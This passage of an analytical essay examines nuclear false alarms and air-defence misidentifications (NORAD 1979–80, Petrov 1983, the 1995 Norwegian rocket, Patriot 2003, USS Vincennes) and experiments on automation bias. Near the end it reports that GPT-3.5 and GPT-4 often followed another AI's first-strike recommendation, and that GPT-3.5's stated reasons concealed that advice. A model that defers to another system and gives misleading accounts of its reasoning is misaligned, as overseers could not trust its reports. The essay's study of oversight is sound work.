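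Whatever its date, the story describes a senior official at home whose only information was a reported number of missiles. According to Gates, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did check by asking for confirmation, but the first reply only gave him a larger number. He dropped the idea of calling the president when someone told him what the other sensors showed. A single second-hand anecdote is weak evidence, but it fits the claim that people who receive only a summary depend on others to find the error in it.

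### Two tests and a training launch, March 1980

After the November alarm, Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody would connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Test data was mistaken for real data twice within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases.

On 5 March, staff were testing the Pave Paws radar in California, which was not yet in service, when its computer treated a simulated missile as real. NORAD convened a missile display conference about a minute later. On 6 March, a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia caused test data to be transmitted as real. Neither alarm went beyond a missile display conference, and no forces reacted.

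People recognized the test data because they knew about the tests. A general was watching each test, and for the second, the staff had given all users 72 hours' notice and kept a voice line open among them. Brown's new precaution had failed to keep test data out of the warning system, but it had let people know what the data were. Software with access only to the sensor readings would have lacked that information.

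The next alarm involved real missiles. At 9:32 p.m. Washington time on 14 March (15 March in Greenwich, the date Hart and Goldwater give), the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference over a launch of submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The senators count four missiles, while Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, mentions two. Launches there were not unusual, but the threat fan of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

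Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the conference, and the president's emergency aircraft started to roll as the conference began. Odom joined the line within a minute. The conference ended after five minutes because the officers had established that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, a peninsula in the Soviet far east. Odom thought the duty officers might have managed without the conference but had been prudent to call it.

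The launch was real, so a second sensor that confirmed it would not have dispelled this alarm. The officers needed a better estimate of where the missiles would land, and they got it by waiting. A program that recognised a familiar training launch and narrowed the predicted impact area sooner could have prevented the conference.

### The failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In late May, a chip in the device that prepared them began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. Nobody at NORAD could see the error, because the data for NORAD's own screens took a different route and it had no display of the outgoing messages.

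The first false numbers appeared on 28 May, lasted six seconds and led to no alert. The second incident began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's 7 June memorandum to Carter, gives most of the times in the table. The 18-second interval comes from Hart and Goldwater.

| Time after the first false display | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles |
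| 18 seconds | The number rises, quickly reaching 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | Bomber crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 minutes | The same screen shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly from the northern radars |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| Later in that conference | A display shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed already |
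| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD soon after the first numbers appeared, and NORAD replied that it had no sign of any launch. Air Force personnel later told the senators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and the numbers differed greatly between posts. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated on 5 June confirms that the direct lines from key sensors to NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon gave no indication of an attack.

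The incident lasted more than half an hour because false numbers kept returning while the officers looked for their source. A second headquarters can help expose a false alarm, but it can also wrongly confirm one. Atlantic Command added to the confusion by incorrectly reporting missile indications a few minutes before the threat assessment conference ended, according to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980).

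According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called that conference to close the incident. The Department of Defense memorandum does not mention this motive, only that the missile display conference became a threat assessment conference after the 220 missiles appeared, and that NORAD then had to give an assessment. The accounts are compatible, since a formal statement from NORAD would be a natural way to close the incident.

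The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat. It stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. Brzezinski's fact sheet says it launched in response to the missile indications, but Brown's later memorandum and the senators connect the launch with the conference. Meanwhile, the president's emergency aircraft had taxied into position for take-off. The false missiles then vanished from the Pentagon's screen, and the senior watch officer there ordered the president's aircraft to wait.

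If a software score could raise a conference to a higher level, aircraft would move under that level's standing procedures before anyone had judged the score.

NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault by returning its computers to the configuration of 3 June. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, while the computers were still sending messages to the other posts. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the one at Fort Ritchie showed 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines again. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, a program that NORAD had installed to catch a repetition missed it.

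The officers responded faster this time, convening a missile display conference within two minutes, and NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the numbers. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum by Odom, notes that the incident did not escalate to a threat assessment conference and that the president's emergency aircraft did not move. The bomber alert ended 17 minutes after the first false number.

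### What made doubt possible

In each case, people had evidence that contradicted the first report. The table lists that evidence and what might happen to it if every command post received a single fused assessment.

| Ground for doubt | Where it helped | Likely effect of one fused assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Working sensors that show no attack | 9 November, 3 and 6 June | Lost if the fused result replaces the direct sensor displays |
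| No confirmation from a second radar | 3 October | Hidden if the result does not show each sensor separately |
| Different numbers at different posts | 3 and 6 June | Mostly lost, except when transmission faults cause the difference |
| Numbers that do not change as an attack would | 3 and 6 June | Lost if software removes inconsistencies before anyone sees them |
| Knowledge that a test is under way | 6 March | Kept if somebody who knows is on the line |
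| Time passing without an impact, or a better track | 3 October, 14 March | Kept if people can afford to wait |

Contradictory and nonsensical data were useful because they are symptoms of faulty equipment. In June 1980, random 2s produced missile totals such as 200 and 2,020, and an officer who knew nothing about the chip could still distrust a display that jumped from one to the other. Software built to produce a coherent account of an attack would tend to remove such symptoms. It might treat a report that 220 missiles had already landed as a data error, drop it and present the rest. Engineers could instead program the software to report the inconsistency as a sign of a fault, but they would have to decide this in advance.

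The November alarm is the closest of the four to a false fused assessment. Its pattern was coherent and had appeared at several posts, so officers had to rely on the sensors. They had direct access to sensor data and found a contradiction in about a minute. If the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command had received only NORAD's display, they would have had to telephone NORAD, whose staff were seeing the same false attack.

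Fusion software that calculated its result from live sensor readings on 9 November or 3 June should have found no missiles. It would still not have prevented the June alarms, which arose after the analysis. It also would not have helped if the simulated attack had entered as artificial sensor readings, because it would have combined several false readings that supported one another and given the attack a high score. If the direct displays had also received the artificial readings, checking them would have revealed no contradiction. Engineers need such simulations to test a warning system, and on 5 March 1980 a radar's computer mistook a simulated missile for a real one.

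The incidents mostly support the prediction about outside evidence. In November and June, the officers who rejected the alarm could see that the sensors had detected nothing, and on 6 March they knew about the test. But in June they also had good reason to distrust the numbers themselves, and might have rejected them even without sensor data, though perhaps more slowly. Because the officers had both kinds of evidence, it is impossible to tell from the June alarms how much each contributed.

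### "Human safeguards" and their critics

The November alarm reassured Brown, who told Carter that the people involved had acted responsibly at every level and that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". On 7 June 1980, he wrote in the Department of Defense memorandum that the new incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious. But he still trusted the people involved. According to the National Security Archive, he wrote a week later that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

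In a State Department memorandum, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) argued that there was no serious risk of a mistaken launch because the computer performed only a "burglar alarm function" and had no direct role in decisions to retaliate. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country depended on computers but "we are not controlled by them". In their view, the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part.

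The more information a warning system gives, the less it resembles a burglar alarm, which only signals that someone should look. The displays of 1980 already gave the number and type of missiles. A learned model that also supplied the targets and a probability would leave much less for the people responding to work out.

The senators thought checklists would be very useful under the enormous pressure of a real attack, but they questioned whether anyone could write one for every scenario. They also questioned whether training gave officers the right balance between following the checklist and using their judgment. Both occurred during the alarms. On 5 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, staff followed their directives and checklists exactly. On 3 October 1979, the officer at the Pentagon avoided a higher-level conference by not doing what the procedure technically required.

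The political scientist Scott Sagan criticised Brown's optimism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the outcome could have been more dangerous if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. If the Kuril launch had taken place during the June alarm, for example, the satellites would have detected real missiles just as the screens showed 200. The officers could not then have dismissed the alarm because the sensors showed nothing. They would have had to argue that the sensors showed too few missiles, which is harder to establish in a few minutes.

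Sagan also thought that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes for failures of organisation and design. The evidence supports him on several points. Before the November alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, and officials had refused for lack of funds. The lines were tested with messages in the format of an attack report, and NORAD had been given no way to see what it was sending. Replacing one chip would not have corrected either decision, and deciding differently would have cost little compared with the risk.

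The official defence also has some merit. Officers rejected all four alarms that reached a threat assessment conference, and NORAD corrected the design faults by adding a display of its outgoing messages and changing the format of the line test. But this record does not establish Brown's "no chance", because all of these alarms happened in peacetime and none lasted long enough to put the final decision before the president.

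The National Security Archive reports that Bruce Blair, who wrote a 1993 study of accidental nuclear war, thought safeguards weakened once launch under attack became part of war planning in the late 1970s. One earlier safeguard was confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. The June alarm illustrates how a country that does not wait for impact loses a way to detect false warnings. If a display shows that 220 missiles have already landed but there have been no explosions, the display is wrong. A president who means to launch before the first impact cannot use that test. Blair also reported that warning failures continued after 1980, although they did not lead to alert measures.

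American safeguards could not control how the Soviet Union interpreted the alerts. In a message, Brezhnev called the November incident "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom dismissed the message as the opening of a propaganda campaign, while Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the concern reasonable and worried about American "complacency". After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond with their own. An unnamed defense official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* argued that mistaken preparations could provoke a real Soviet attack.

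Brown also told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. After the June alarms, according to Budura, a new rule barred Strategic Air Command from alerting its forces until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the system or data arrived directly from the sensors. The rule would have kept the bomber crews in their quarters on 3 June, but it could also have delayed the response to a real attack, because crews would have had to wait for NORAD if the direct lines were out of order.

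## Soviet, Russian and air-defence cases

In 1979 and 1980, American officers could compare the computers' displays with data directly from some of the sensors. In other cases, people had less to compare an automated warning against. A Soviet officer in 1983 and Russian commanders in 1995 rejected false alarms. In 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system accepted two false alarms and killed three airmen on their own side. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, the radar correctly showed an aircraft climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending.

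### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched an ICBM. Four more reports followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker, whose staff had to validate any launch the Soviet warning satellites detected before reporting it to the main early-warning command centre. Forden, Podvig and Postol write in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that the satellites had entered the Soviet command system only that year. Ground radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, and the Soviet military hoped the satellites would extend this to about 30. Petrov recalled in later interviews that the system had given the alert its highest reliability rating.

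The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc, so a rising missile would stand out against black space and the long path through the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. That night the satellite on duty, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun lay on one line. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds over Malmstrom reflected sunlight to the satellite, and that each new launch report came from another cloud. They call this a guess, but it has some indirect support, because the next year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping another satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same fields from a different angle.

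If they are right, the rising count was misleading, because all five launch reports had the same cause and were no stronger evidence than one.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubt. He expected an American attack to be massive and reasoned that nobody would start a war with five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellite technology. *Nuclear Near Miss*, on Johnson's Russia List, adds that the ground radars showed no sign of an attack. However, the radars could not have detected the missiles for about the first 15 minutes, so Petrov would have had to wait before their readings could help him judge the warning.

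Petrov's main argument was that the system had reported too few missiles for a real attack. An officer with only the summary could have made the same argument, which counts against the prediction that people catch errors mostly with evidence from outside the faulty part of the system. But the argument would have failed if sunlight had glinted off 200 clouds, because the report would then have matched his idea of a real attack. It would also have led him to dismiss a genuine strike by a few missiles, such as one aimed at command posts to prepare for a larger attack.

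Accounts differ on what reached Petrov's superiors. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that Petrov said he had defied protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. Forden and colleagues think the computers may have sent the launch reports to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's own account suggests that its officers were calling him for more information. Both versions could be true if the General Staff already had them and Petrov withheld only his validation, telling its officers that he doubted the reports. In that case, some of the credit belongs to officers above him who also held back.

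Most of the story depends on Petrov's own account. The incident was secret until the early 1990s, and in 2000 some Russians still denied that any false alarm had occurred. Petrov also had a reputation to defend, since he believed investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat for a system that officials had rushed into service. The sun's position and the additional satellite make it likely that there was an alarm, but they don't show what he thought or told others during it.

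### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radars detected it, and it closely resembled a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. Forden and colleagues reconstructed the resemblance from the rocket's flight path:

- The first two stages fell away too low for the radars to detect.
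- The third stage burned out below the radar horizon but coasted above it. It then trailed the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would.
- The fourth stage had a speed and altitude like those of a Trident on its second stage.
- The rocket dropped its nosecone at about the height and speed at which a Trident does.

They think the radar computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm when they detected this sequence, though Russia has never released the details. If so, the software correctly applied a rule that the rocket happened to satisfy.

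Although it was alone and flying away from Russia, the rocket could have looked like the start of an attack because it crossed the route that American ICBMs would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding high above that route could have blinded the radars before a larger strike. Russian satellites watching the American silo fields showed no launches, which gave commanders one good independent check. They had no equivalent check on submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific.

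The commanders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, before ending the alert. Forden and colleagues estimate that Tridents fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after a radar first detected them, so in a real attack of that kind the officers would have waited too long.

The scientists had notified more than 30 countries of the launch, including Russia, but nobody passed the notice to the radar operators, according to a reference work quoted in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). Better radar software would not have made up for the missing notice, although a program that checked detections against announced launches might have helped if somebody had entered this one.

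President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "black suitcase", the briefcase that links the president to his commanders, for the first time. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the system automatically activated everything up to the briefcase. He wrote that the alert status fell within minutes, reportedly without any alert reaching the launch crews.

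Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, told Russia Matters in 2020 that the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army but was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene the next day. *False alarm, nuclear danger*, which he co-wrote with two others in 2000, states that Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm. Podvig now rates the danger at three out of ten, partly because Russia's standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory.

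The accounts that Russia Matters collected offer little support for two much stronger claims that others have made about the incident. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, and the arms control advocate Joseph Cirincione wrote that generals were believed to have advised Yeltsin to launch. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, testified in 1996 that there had been some sort of alert but "not a full strategic alert".

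Both sides had reasons to distort the story. Yeltsin's army was doing badly in Chechnya, and the Moscow newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. Podvig relied partly on people who knew the warning system from inside and may have wanted to defend it. Podvig's account is still more plausible because it fits what others reported about the launch crews and does not depend on a politician's announcement.

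The dispute affects what the case can show about automated assessment. If Sokov is right, a computer's classification activated the president's briefcase before anyone had assessed it. On Podvig's account, officers dealt with the warning several levels below the president, much as the Americans did in their missile display conferences.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot system's radar and computer track aircraft and missiles, classify them and guide interceptors to them. During the invasion of Iraq, its crews mainly defended against ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

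On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display identified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft electronically, got no answer and fired, killing both men aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings, the Patriot's programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them.

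The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the aircraft's classification and its destruction. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

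The crew's independent evidence was also poor. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the general picture of allied air traffic. The electronic query should have been a separate check on the classification, but it failed on both sides. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded one of the codes that allied aircraft were using. The computer also counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the missing reply both contributed to the classification and seemed to confirm it.

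On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing its pilot. This time several posts conferred before the launch. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told its headquarters, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. According to the official summary, these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they had detected the same hostile missile. Headquarters then ordered the launch.

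This is the closest known parallel to a warning conference whose members all accept the same false assessment. If the same radar and software design misled both batteries, their agreement was only weak evidence that they were right, as in the earlier calculation about repeated errors. The official summary does not explain why the operators were fooled, so a shared software fault is likely but unproven.

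Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that operational tests had already revealed problems in the way Patriot classified tracks. Developers did not fully correct them, and warnings about them did not reach the crews' training or procedures. An Army inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment. Hawley thinks the operators largely did what the Army had taught them. Over 25 years, automation had gradually turned them into supervisors of a machine, but the Army had not changed its training to match.

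Official accounts placed the blame differently. US Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to its transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with classification criteria, rules of engagement, training and the battery's isolation. The British list is more useful for judging automation because most of these factors would have been present even if the transponder had worked.

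The crews' trust had some basis, however. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight with clear success and one with probable success. Allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights, but by Hawley's count those two made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American units. The share was high because real threats were so rare, as with the classifier scores discussed earlier. The board recommended giving operators more control.

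### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used. Seven minutes later the captain, William Rogers, ordered his crew to shoot it down. All 290 people aboard died. The ship's Aegis system, then the US Navy's most advanced for tracking aircraft, recorded the airliner climbing steadily throughout the flight. But in the last minute or so, officers told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

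The descent report followed a series of earlier mistakes. Under standing instructions, crews had to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as a possible enemy until they had identified it. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), an operator then received a brief military transponder code and announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had to move his equipment's search area by hand to follow the airliner, and it may still have been pointing at the airport. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 identification.

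The label did not come from an automated classifier. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs noted that Aegis was not designed to identify an aircraft's type and that the decision still required human judgment. The case therefore supports the idea that any early label can shape later judgments, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

The petty officer who reported the descent had a read-out that should have shown the aircraft climbing. He repeated his report at every pause on the internal voice circuit and was eventually shouting. Rogers's adviser on air defence passed the report on without looking at his own read-out, which was in front of him. The adviser testified that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with and found reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude, and he relied on the adviser. Three other crew members also believed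 the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

It is still unclear why anyone reported a descent. General George Crist, a senior reviewer of the investigation, favoured medical experts' suggestion that under stress the man's mind had rejected data that did not fit the attack he expected. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the US Navy, points instead to Aegis, which had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got accurate data about the jet instead of the airliner. If Cox is right, the renumbering contributed to a mistake that people usually attribute to the crew alone. But it explains the first report of a descent better than the repeated ones.

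The reviewers also disagreed about how much the report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered warnings, and Rogers had only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Rogers had earlier obtained permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held off because nobody had detected the radar emissions expected from a fighter. The information he received got worse while he waited.

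Another ship, the frigate USS Sides, had better evidence. Its commander, David Carlson, noticed that the aircraft was climbing and emitting no fighter radar signals, and he concluded that it was an airliner. Cox writes that Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had a better picture. So although people misreported the data in this case, one officer still deferred to a machine, or at least to its reputation. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending* quoted anonymous officials as saying that a second frigate, the Montgomery, had also found the airliner in level flight or climbing.

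A more assertive automated system might have saved the airliner. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended examining whether the large display could mark aircraft as ascending or descending. With that marking, Rogers could have checked a shouted report against a measurement within a second or two. This supports using software in attack assessment, provided that it shows people the measurements they need and doesn't replace those measurements with a conclusion.

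### Recent cases

Good evidence about staff approving AI-generated assessments is scarce. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes Central Command acknowledging that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both aviators ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic. Confirmation of the shootdown does not establish that software classified the jet as a missile and that the crew accepted that classification.

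Some press reports are more directly relevant but less certain. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds approving a person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to examine targets independently. The account, mentioned earlier, of the AI-assisted error about a Chinese ship is also a press report.

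None of these is a confirmed case of staff approving a false AI assessment of an incoming attack. The older cases are better documented, but their software followed rules that engineers wrote, so they are better evidence of how people treat an automated result than of how a learned model would fail.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time available | Independent evidence | Cost of wrongly dismissing the threat | Was the machine right? | What people did |
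|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Up to 30 minutes before impact | None at first; ground radars later | Loss of about half the warning time | No | Rejected the alarm |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Possibly under 10 minutes | Satellites, for silo-based missiles only | Blinded radars before a larger attack | Detected a real rocket but probably misclassified it | Waited, then rejected the alarm |
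| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | A failed transponder check and a weak radio link | Loss of the battery and its crew | No | Fired |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not public; reports came seconds apart | A second battery, probably with the same weaknesses | Deaths among the troops below | Probably not | Fired |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 5 minutes, with under 1 for the final decision | Altitude read-outs and other ships' radars | Loss of the ship | Yes, about altitude | Misreported the data and fired |

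Lack of time explains only some of the fatal mistakes. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery had waited a little longer, but Rogers's adviser needed only to glance at his console. Independent evidence is also not enough by itself. Carlson had it and kept silent, and the F/A-18 crews had a second opinion that probably shared the first one's error. People need to see the evidence, know that it is independent and feel free to report it.

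Differences in cost make the comparison with nuclear warning harder. Let F be the harm of firing at something harmless and M the harm of failing to fire at a real threat. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when

probability of a real threat > F / (F + M)

To take invented ratios, if losing a Patriot battery would be five times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the crew should fire at any target with more than about a 17 per cent chance of being hostile. A president should be more than 99 per cent sure that an attack is real before launching the silo missiles if starting a nuclear war by mistake is 99 times as bad as losing them. A battery crew could therefore reasonably act on a warning that a president should reject. The Patriot cases resemble the early steps in a warning conference, such as starting bomber engines, more than they resemble a decision to launch.

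### Selection in the public record

The way cases become public would produce much the same pattern in the table, with officers rejecting false nuclear alarms and air-defence crews accepting false warnings, even if both groups were equally careful.

Governments investigate when an air-defence crew shoots down an airliner or a friendly aircraft, but they have no incident to investigate when a crew doubts the display and holds its fire. If crews met 100 false classifications and accepted five, only those five would lead to inquiries and newspaper articles. Crews would have accepted every false classification in the record, although the true share was 5 per cent. The Defense Science Board's public summary gives the number of allied flights but not how often Patriot labelled one of them as a missile and the crew refused to fire.

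The record of nuclear warning has the opposite selection bias. It contains only alarms that somebody rejected, because if leaders had accepted a false alarm and launched, few people might be left to study it. Governments also disclose these alarms unevenly. The Soviet Union kept its 1983 alarm secret for years, while Yeltsin announced the 1995 one within a day, perhaps because it suited him.

The cases can show how an error gets past people who were supposed to catch it, because inquiries trace those steps in detail. Estimating how often this happens would require the logs of ordinary shifts, including every false classification that an operator dismissed and forgot.

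## Experiments and simulations with people

In an experiment, researchers know which of the machine's answers are wrong, so they can count how often participants accept a wrong one. They can also withhold the machine's answer from some participants to find out how people judge without it. Researchers can't do either with the public records of real alarms. However, participants in experiments are usually students or survey volunteers, and they face no real consequences if they start a simulated nuclear war.

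### A simulated nuclear warning

The experiment closest to attack assessment comes from an undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarized in the online post *AI-nuclear integration*. A thesis committee had read the work, but no journal had published it when the post appeared.

The 113 participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. Each description listed 25 warning signs, some harmless and some alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the probability of a North Korean nuclear launch and to decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

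One group had only the warning signs. The other two also received a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data. For one of these two groups, the assessments roughly matched the outcomes of the first four crises, while for the other, they rated one low-risk crisis as highly dangerous.

In the fifth crisis, the warning signs suggested little danger, but the supposed AI put the probability of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first. The percentages below are Tao's, and the numbers of people are calculated from them and the total of 113.

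| Group | Launched a strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI with a good record | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

An AI with a good record more than tripled the launch rate, but the increase amounts to eight people. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from 5 to 41 percentage points. The AI probably swayed people, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

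Across the five crises, participants tended to launch once they put the probability of an enemy launch above about 61 per cent, so anyone who simply adopted the AI's figure of 67 per cent would usually have launched. The AI's figure had a substantial effect. It raised the group's own estimates of the danger, and about a third of the group launched, but the other 24 people rejected the recommendation.

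Some of what Tao counts as automation bias may have been reasonable trust. The AI supposedly used the same 25 warning signs as the participants, so its warning contained no new evidence. But someone who had found the AI right four times could sensibly think it interpreted the signs better than a beginner.

The experiment also differs from a warning conference, in which NORAD's commander gives an assessment and leaves the choice of response to others. Tao's AI both gave a probability and recommended a strike, so the result does not show which of the two influenced people. No group received the same advice from a human expert, and Tao acknowledges that participants might have followed a credible human just as readily.

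Tao also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without the AI's advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. When advised by the AI with a good record, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Both models are now several generations old and ten runs are few, but the result is a reason to doubt that a second model would provide an independent check if it received the first one's conclusion. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's stated reasons left out the AI's advice and cited high-risk warning signs instead. An officer reading them would not have known that the model was following another system's advice.

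### Missed and mistaken responses

Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make with an automated aid. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues of an omission error as a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error is following the aid when it is wrong. An officer makes an omission error by overlooking a real launch because a filter discarded it, and a commission error by accepting a false report of an attack.

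*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both kinds of error among 120 senior medical students, who prescribed drugs for invented patients on a simulated computer system. Correct support reduced missed prescribing errors by 38.3 to 46.6 per cent compared with no support, depending on the type of case. Incorrect support increased them by 24.5 to 33.3 per cent. The students also accepted 51.7 to 65.8 per cent of false alerts, with the highest rate in the simplest cases, so the difficulty of checking does not explain the errors.

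These figures also support the case for automation. Software that was right only half the time would still have slightly reduced the number of missed errors, though its false alerts would have caused new errors. Software that was nearly always right would have helped the students a great deal. In most work, many small improvements can outweigh an occasional serious error, but no number of them would outweigh a false alarm that led to a nuclear launch.

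Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Before each rating, the radiologists received a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

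| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong. The wrong suggestions may not have caused the whole drop in accuracy, because the right ones probably helped the radiologists reach the higher scores.

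Professionals also follow wrong advice when the consequences are real. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. Patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent of cases.

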